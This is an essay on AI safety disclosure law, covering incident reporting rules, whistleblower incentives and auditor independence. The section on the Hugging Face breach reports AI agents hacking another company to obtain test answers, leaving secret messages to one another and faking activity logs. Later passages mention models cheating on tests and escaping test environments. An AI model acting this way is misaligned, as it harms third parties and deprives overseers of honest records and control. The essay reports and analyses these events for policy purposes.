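Finally, people may not be suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment. One participant saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second participant or stay silent. The second participant earned more for guessing the number accurately, and the first earned more when the guess was high. Participants mostly showed high numbers and hid low ones. Many guessers assumed that the hidden numbers were higher than they really were, so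 the first participant earned more by hiding a low number than by showing it. Guessers did better when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing, but customers of AI companies rarely get that feedback.

Even if customers always suspected the worst of companies that stayed silent, that would not be enough to make AI developers disclose risks to other people. People who eat in a dirty restaurant get ill themselves, but a company that buys a model to write software may not care much whether the model could help someone attack a stranger. The developer can therefore lose few sales by not disclosing that risk.

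### What happened when governments required disclosure

The best-known evidence for mandatory disclosure comes from restaurants in Los Angeles County, which had to post hygiene grades from 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

Later research has overturned the health result. Using more hospital records and adding illnesses that doctors must report to the authorities, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The original method also produced the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties, where grading had not changed. Restaurants may still have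 become cleaner, but higher scores are weak evidence of that, because inspectors may be tempted to overlook a fault when deducting one point would lose a restaurant its A.

Companies can also improve a published figure without improving what it measures. When New York and Pennsylvania published each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for heart bypass surgery, David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker patients had worse outcomes. A developer could similarly choose tests that its model is likely to pass.

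The evidence from American mines is more encouraging. In 2010 Congress required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so the law changed only where they appeared. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these owners' mines with mines not covered by the requirement. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% relative to the other mines. Output per worker also fell, which suggests that owners gave up some output to make their mines safer and did not just record fewer accidents. Investors also seemed to become more aware of safety, judging by share prices and the holdings of investment funds.

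Disclosure can change a company's conduct only if someone reads the information, understands it and can respond in a way the company cares about. Investors already read financial reports, an injury count is easy to understand, and shareholders can respond by selling their shares. AI disclosures often fail at one of these steps. Few customers will read a report of several hundred pages on a new model, and many who do cannot judge its tests for biological weapons risks. An official may understand a confidential incident report but have no power to order a change.

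### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law's text, shows that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework", a policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. If they assess risks from using their models internally, they must send the state a confidential summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

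Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the act repeats California's law word for word (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Illinois has a similar law that also requires outside audits.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025) notes. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies that sign the code must also give the AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market.

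| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Incidents covered | Mainly death, injury or enormous damage | Same definition | Serious harm and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
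| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states also require developers to tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's and can also start sooner. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company has 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. California gives a company 15 days from when it discovers an incident, so a company that investigates slowly can argue that it has not yet discovered one.

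The difference in fines is much larger. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or 500 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation. If honest reporting would cost that developer $10 million in delays, paying an American fine would cost it less, even if the state were certain to discover the violation.

The recipients also differ in what they can do with a report. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass it to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, but only the attorney general can sue. New York's office can write rules and ask for more information, and it charges each large developer a proportional share of its costs. The AI Office has much stronger powers than either state office.

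California and New York exempt incident reports from public records laws, so most incident information stays secret. The public gets an anonymous annual summary, first due in California on 1 January 2027 and in New York a year later. Because there are only five to ten frontier developers, a summary with enough detail to be useful may also reveal which company it describes.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is an assessment of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, made a year after the law passed. They describe the law as a response to a dilemma in which early rules may be wrong but waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws. They leave California to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident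 reports. They also urge the state to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report's contributors and advisers included Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, Ball, now at OpenAI, and a researcher who has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53 made a poor start, judging by the evidence it produced. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports. The most important AI incident of the year did not lead to a mandatory report.

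### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test of their hacking ability, apparently to find the answers to the test. To see what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. About 700 AI agents, copies of a model that act without supervision, took part in the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

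On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident
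- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so deception was the only ground for reporting that could apply. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception, and only in a test designed to bring that behaviour out. This is narrower than KQED's report that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill rather than to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably did not apply. They were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI. They thought the hardest element to prove was that an incident with limited damage showed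 a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Evidence of deception became stronger after the hearing, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. California's decision is still defensible because of the requirement about catastrophic risk. But the state made it before this evidence was public, and a company applying the law has the same difficulty. As Arnold and Llerena point out, the company must answer hard questions about deception and risk to decide whether it has to report, although reports are meant to help officials answer those questions.

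Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws might have covered the incident. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that California's lawmakers narrowed a requirement to report hacking so that it applied only to cases involving physical harm. New York's original bill required companies to report some incidents even if they had only the potential to cause serious harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. The final version adopted California's definition and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

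The EU's rules seem to fit the incident better, since the code covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* found the code's reporting criteria unclear. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says OpenAI notified EU authorities. OpenAI may have done this after publishing its blog post, which is how the EU learned of the breach, according to Brando Benifei.

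OpenAI disclosed a good deal without any legal order, and more than a company would have if it wanted only to protect its image. It published its own account and let METR and Redwood investigate. It acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were escaping from their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarizes the company's technical report.

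But OpenAI also decided which questions the outside investigators could ask. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore learned much more about the agents' behaviour than about the managers' decisions. Members of Congress asked for key records with little success, and California's attorney general has opened an investigation.

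### Reporting near misses

GovAI's main proposal is to make developers report near misses as well as actual harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. If one incident in 50 injures someone, a regulator that receives reports only of injuries will, on average, first learn of the problem at the fiftieth incident. Near-miss reports would let it start asking questions after the first.

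GovAI also proposes covering incidents during training, testing and internal use, since a developer's most capable models are often ones it has not released. It wants independent investigations of serious cases, so that the company could not limit the questions as OpenAI did. Developers would have to preserve specified records and make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever was running it. The EU code already requires companies to keep track of relevant information before an incident because such evidence is easily lost or overwritten, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

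After an incident, a developer would have to plan how to fix the failure, and someone would check that it had done so and share the lessons with other companies. Some developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already have a voluntary agreement to share some warnings about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes this agreement but found the details of how they use it unclear. GovAI also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

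A broad duty to report near misses could overwhelm a small agency. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and if companies had to report every attempt, officials would struggle to find the important cases. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for information that would change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities or a security failure. Companies could send a brief notice of an urgent incident first and a full account later, and include less urgent events in periodic reports.

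Near-miss reports also depend on the company recognising a near miss. OpenAI did not act on warning signs before the breach, so a legal duty to report might not have produced a report. The duty would at least have made someone at the company responsible for deciding whether each escape was reportable, and a record of that decision would have helped investigators later.

California has moved towards these proposals. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). The company had already disclosed its own incident, so it had reason to want its competitors to face the same scrutiny. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations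 followed on 18 November and include wider incident reporting, minimum safety standards set by the state, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The statute defines a critical safety incident, so the definition will not change until the legislature amends it.

Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on transparency and incident reporting, two days after OpenAI's disclosure (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Both state laws let officials accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule in place of the state's reporting requirement. New York would still receive copies of the federal reports.

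### Vague promises and missing tests

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. A company that promises to run 20 named tests before each release breaks the law if it runs 19, but it is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a promise to do "appropriate testing." Both face the same maximum fine, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less or to make vaguer promises. New York's law gives officials a better basis for rejecting a vague answer, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

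A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Readers can then see whether it has dropped a promise, but the law does not stop the company from dropping one. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Competition alone could explain this, even if SB 53 had no effect.

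The state may not notice when a company breaks a precise promise. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The law bans developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which helps make their claims credible. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and officials who cannot inspect the evidence will struggle to show that a statement doesn't qualify.

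Disclosure rules can also discourage testing. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that sellers who must disclose whatever they know may prefer not to test their products. Suppose a test costs $5 million and has a 30% chance of finding a problem that the company would have to publish, causing delays that cost $500 million. The expected cost of running the test is $5 million + 0.3 × $500 million, or $155 million. A company that considers only money will skip the test unless the law requires it or the company expects to lose more later from an undiscovered problem.

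Arnold and Llerena see this danger in laws that require companies to report the results of risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them. SB 53 has the same weakness, because companies publish summaries only of assessments done under their own frameworks. A disclosure law therefore needs a list of compulsory tests. The state standards that California is considering could supply one, but officials would have to update the list often, and companies might train their models to do well on the listed tests.

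Some secrecy is necessary because a full account of how a model could help make a biological weapon, or of how it got into another company's systems, might help criminals. California's SB 53 lets developers remove passages from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each omission as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York's original bill would have let officials read most of the missing passages, but the final law uses California's wording. A regulator bound to secrecy could check whether a sample of the omitted passages contains real secrets, without making them public.

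### Disclosure to shareholders

Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, it has ongoing disclosure duties under American securities law, as Alphabet and Meta do. The mine study suggests that these duties could matter, because investors can punish a company faster than most officials can. Investors can also sue over misleading statements. By contrast, New York's law gives private parties no right to sue, and only the attorney general can recover penalties under SB 53.

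Securities law covers "material" facts, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. An incident that cost a $1 trillion company $50 million would reduce the company's value by 0.005%, which few investors would notice. The incident could still be material if it showed that the company had lost control of its best models or might have to withdraw them. But a danger that affected only people outside the company might never become material.

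In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over half-truths, but not over silence alone, under the main securities fraud rule against misleading statements. A developer may therefore be liable if it tells investors that its models "could" escape from a test environment when it knows that they already have. A developer that does not raise the subject may be safe unless another rule requires disclosure. Lawyers may respond by advising companies to publish less about safety.

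In 2023, the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it was material. The rule covers threats to a company's own systems and data, so if an AI model broke into a listed company's systems, that company might have to file a report but the model's developer might not.

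## Employees who report problems: protection and rewards

Disclosure rules usually depend on someone inside the company deciding that an event is reportable. An employee who disagrees with that decision can go to an official or a director. Engineers on a testing team know which tests managers cancelled, which results they left out and which warnings they ignored. Officials and outside directors might need months and a legal order to get this information.

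### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2024, told a Senate committee that employees would lose all their shares if they refused, and that they had to keep the agreement's existence secret (San Francisco Public Press, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025). Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of shares at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. But a threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

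In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They objected to confidentiality agreements and to whistleblower laws that protect only people who report lawbreaking. Many of the risks that worried them were not illegal. Lawmakers have since tried to address both complaints. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, still gives restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for his federal bill.

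### What an employee stands to lose

Let *A* be the award for a successful report, *s* the chance of getting it, and *C* the value in dollars that the employee places on doing the right thing. Let *L* be the loss of job, shares and reputation if the company retaliates, and *r* the chance that it does. Reporting is worthwhile for the employee if

*sA* + *C* > *rL*.

The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of what the government collects in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. If California copied those percentages, its maximum fine of $1 million per violation would yield an award of at most $300,000. If it also copied the SEC's threshold, a single violation would yield no award, because the fine could not exceed $1 million.

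Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year and has $3 million of unvested shares, which they forfeit if they leave. If they report a problem, there is a 50% chance they will lose the job, and finding another would take six months. The possible loss is $3.25 million, so the expected loss is $1.625 million. If the state has a 50% chance of winning the maximum fine, the expected award is $150,000. Reporting would therefore leave the engineer almost $1.5 million worse off on average, and their moral reasons for doing it would have to outweigh that loss. Kokotajlo risked more than that with no prospect of an award, but an oversight system that relies on such people will miss many problems.

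| Rule | Expected award | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine, 30% award | $150,000 | $1,625,000 |
| $10 million fine, 30% award | $1,500,000 | $1,625,000 |
| Fixed award of $3.25 million | $1,625,000 | $1,625,000 |
| $1 million fine, 30% award, shares protected | $150,000 | $125,000 |

An early version of California's SB 53 had a maximum fine of $10 million, which would almost have closed the gap. At the SEC's lowest rate of 10%, the fine would have to be $32.5 million to close it. A fixed award would not depend on the size of the fine, but the state would pay out more than it collected, so it would need another source of money, such as a fee on developers.

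Protecting the shares is the cheapest option for the state, because the company only has to hand over shares it had already promised. The protection is worth much less if the employee must first win a lawsuit, so a law could let the shares keep vesting on schedule once an official confirms that the report had a reasonable basis. The employee would still lose money if the report lowered the share price. A 10% fall would cost this engineer $300,000, as much as the largest award.

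The example leaves out new shares from the next employer, which could replace part of the loss. But few other frontier developers exist, and some may avoid hiring a person who reported a previous employer. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired after she protested a colleague's dismissal, said she had been terrified that she would never work in technology again. San Francisco Public Press found that the AI whistleblowers who testified to Congress or signed the 2024 letter had continued their careers, while some who exposed Meta's conduct faced years of unemployment.

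### Who uncovers fraud, and whether money helps

The best evidence on insiders comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) identified who revealed each reported fraud in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In this early version of the study, employees revealed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, and the SEC only 6%.

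Dyck and colleagues tested whether money matters by comparing health care with other industries. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the proceeds. Such suits are common in health care because the government pays many of the bills. In the version of the study published in 2010, employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere. Rewards may not explain the whole difference, because fraud may be easier for staff to spot in a hospital's bills than in a bank's accounts. The study found no sign that the rewards produced more frivolous suits. Employees might want compensation because reporting fraud can harm their careers. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing the job, leaving under pressure or getting substantially different duties.

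*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) has stronger evidence that rewards themselves change behaviour. It examines what happened after appeals-court decisions increased the financial incentive to sue under the False Claims Act. Whistleblowers filed more suits, and the government investigated for longer and joined a higher percentage of the suits. A higher percentage also ended in settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted false claims, those percentages should have fallen.

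The awards in these cases would not persuade many AI engineers to report problems. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, estimates the expected award at about $140,000, which helps to offset lost income. For an engineer who forfeited $3 million in unvested shares, it would replace less than 5% of their value.

Rewards may also prevent misconduct. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Heemin Lee estimated that exposure to state versions of the False Claims Act cut a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%, and that the SEC's programme had a similar effect. A later study by Lee and Philip Berger, published in 2022, also found that the SEC programme deterred fraud. In their research survey *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd call the evidence "rather encouraging".

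These results may not carry over to AI safety. Accounting fraud often leads to large penalties, so a whistleblower who receives a percentage can earn a large reward. A dangerous release that breaks no law leads to no penalty, and therefore no reward. The existing programmes could still help where a developer lies to investors or to a government customer. The False Claims Act allows triple damages, so if a false safety claim made a $100 million contract worthless, the damages could reach $300 million and the whistleblower's share could be $45 million to $90 million. The whistleblower would have to show that the claim mattered to the government's decision to pay.

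### False reports and bypassed managers

Critics worry that rewards attract false reports. In a 2019 version of their study, Dey and colleagues found that only 30% of False Claims Act cases ended in settlement, and they acknowledged that this raised concern about meritless allegations. A case can also fail because an honest employee could not get the documents, so the other 70% were not all false.

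Tips are easier to submit than lawsuits. The SEC received about 25,000 in its 2024 financial year, and more than half came from two people. It pays only for tips that lead to a successful case, but someone still has to read the baseless ones. A lawyer who works for a share of the award has a reason to reject weak cases before they reach the government. An AI agency with a few dozen staff would need lawyers to screen tips in this way, or a rule that lets it ignore repeated baseless tips.

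Companies also complain that rewards lead employees to bypass internal channels, where managers could fix a problem faster. Dey and colleagues found that half of the whistleblowers in their sample had reported internally before going to the government. Employees were less likely to report internally first at companies with weak governance. Those companies were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate, so some employees had good reason to bypass internal channels.

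The details of a reward programme affect whether employees report a problem internally or to the regulator. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of the internal report when it considers them for an award. But in 2018 the Supreme Court held that the law that created the programme protects people from retaliation only if they report to the SEC. Employees of listed companies who report only internally have to rely on an older law for protection.

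The SEC's waiting period for some employees would also work badly for AI. Compliance staff and internal auditors normally can't receive an award until 120 days after they report internally, because finding problems is already their job. At a frontier developer, the safety staff who tested a dangerous model know the most about it, and the company might release it long before the 120 days had passed. Awards based on the size of the penalty also give employees a reason to wait while the violation grows. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and an AI agency would need the same power.

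### What the law protects

None of the laws or bills below offers an award. They differ mainly in whom they cover and how they treat reports of danger that involves no violation of the law.

| Rule | People covered | Lawful but dangerous conduct covered |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
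| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and individual contractors, current and former | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and independent contractors, current and former | Failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, directors and others | Conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules |

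SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees for reporting a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. San Francisco Public Press reports that amendments in September 2025 removed contractors and board members from the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version on the grounds that companies feared for their trade secrets and wanted to avoid being "dragged in public". Concern about trade secrets is a reason to limit who may receive a report, but a weaker reason to exclude contractors who report to the attorney general in confidence.

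Under the law's text, in AGORA's copy, an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which can be a risk of future harm. The newspaper described the law more narrowly, writing that it generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. The feared harm must be very large, however. An employee who expected a model to injure 30 people would not qualify unless the company was also breaking the law. Staff outside the safety roles can use California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking, including breaches of SB 53.

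SB 53's clause about the "loss of value of equity" probably prevents a fall in share prices from counting as a billion-dollar disaster, since the statute uses property damage to help define catastrophic risks and safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press instead reads the clause as barring whistleblowers from recovering money when their shares fall. Under either reading, SB 53 does not explicitly guarantee that dismissed employees keep their unvested shares.

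Retaliation is hard to prove because companies usually give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes easier for covered employees. Once they show that a protected report contributed to the company's decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. But the executive's concerns were about child safety, which would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

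The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover more people and smaller dangers than current law does, as well as security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the escape that led to the Hugging Face breach and warned the government. Current law might not protect that employee, but the bill probably would if OpenAI had failed to respond properly.

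Employees who won a case under the bill could get their job back, double back pay and compensation for other damage. Employees could not sign these rights away or be required to go to arbitration first. For the engineer in the earlier example, double back pay for six months would be $500,000. The bill does not mention equity, so recovering the $3 million of shares would depend on whether a court treated them as compensation or ordered another remedy.

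The bill has not moved since it was referred to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The original bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Employees could also lose state protections if Congress overrides state law without replacing them. One proposal would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

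The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. People can report to the authorities without telling the company first, and can go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The American rules in the table protect reports to officials and managers, but not to journalists. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted online tool that lets insiders report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. But most employees of the American developers work in the United States, and a European court may be unable to help an engineer dismissed in San Francisco. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among those to whom employees can safely report.

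### Who reads a report first

SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report problems anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month, and must share all reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director the report accuses. Managers therefore cannot lawfully keep a report from the board, but they can investigate it themselves first and send it to directors up to three months later with their own explanation. By then, the company may have released the model the report concerns.

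Going straight to the board can be risky for employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the company had given him a warning for sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. It would be safer for urgent reports to go simultaneously to the head of safety and an outside director on the safety committee, who could ask for the raw test results before managers wrote a reply. American listed companies must already have a channel for accounting complaints to reach the board's audit committee.

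Anonymity offers limited protection in a small team. If only five people saw a test result, a manager who guesses at random has a 20% chance of naming the right one, and writing style or working hours may narrow the choice further. Requiring each of the five to send the board a short assessment before every release would help, because managers could not then identify a critic just by finding out who had contacted a director.

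Reports to California's attorney general go first to lawyers, who can recognise a missed deadline but may need technical help to tell whether a model's behaviour is dangerous. The attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports each year from January 2027. The summary would be more useful if it also stated how many reports a technical expert had examined and how long each examination took.

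## Auditors and industry-run standards bodies: who hires and pays them

Outside auditors can look for the same problems that employees report, with less risk to their careers. But in most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. A strict auditor may lose that client and deter others, so leniency can be profitable as long as nobody finds out.

Let *V* be the profit an auditor expects from future work for a client, and *d* the rise in the chance of losing that work after a critical report. Let *p* be the chance that someone exposes a false clean report, and *F* what the auditor would lose if that happened. Honesty pays if

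*pF* > *dV*.

Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year from a frontier developer and hopes to keep the client for five years, so the client's value, *V*, is $10 million. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points (*d*), it costs the auditor $4 million on average. If an auditor who withholds criticism has a 5% chance of being caught, the loss from being caught must exceed $80 million to make honest reporting more profitable. If someone rechecks enough of the work to raise that chance to 20%, the loss need only exceed $20 million. If the developer can neither choose nor dismiss the auditor, *d* falls to zero and almost any penalty is enough.

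Even a huge potential loss does not always keep auditors honest. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron's accounting fraud came out the next year, and Andersen collapsed in 2002. The danger probably failed to deter Andersen partly because the partners who handled Enron depended on it for much of their own success, while the whole firm shared the risk.

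### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should hire and pay auditors comes from another experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996, a court order had required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. The rules already included the usual safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not serve the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

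*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore could not have done the full work for the fee.

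The economists took all 473 plants that needed such audits in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them in a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
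- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The engineers also repeated some readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found 59%. Auditors had reported 73% just below the limit, but the engineers found 19% in that range. Many auditors had apparently invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

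Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not from better auditors. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39% of soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

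The plants also polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is because honest audits changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

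The experiment cannot show how much each change mattered, because the treated plants got all the changes at once. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and skip the work, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call both figures tentative. In 2015 Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state, using software that assigns auditors at random.

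Rechecking an auditor's work would be easier in some ways for AI than for pollution. A second team can run the same test on the same version of a model, provided the developer has kept it, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But competent evaluators are more likely to disagree about whether a model's behaviour is dangerous than competent engineers are to disagree about a pollution reading. A bonus for matching the second team could therefore reward auditors for guessing what that team will think. It would be safer to base the bonus only on factual matters, such as whether the auditor ran every test and recorded the results correctly.

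Random assignment would also have very few auditors to choose from, because few firms can audit a frontier developer. An auditor might need months to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Since the 1970s, the largest agencies have charged the issuer of the debt rather than the investors who rely on the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that bundled mortgages into securities could approach several agencies and hire the one that promised the best rating. In 2006, Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis.

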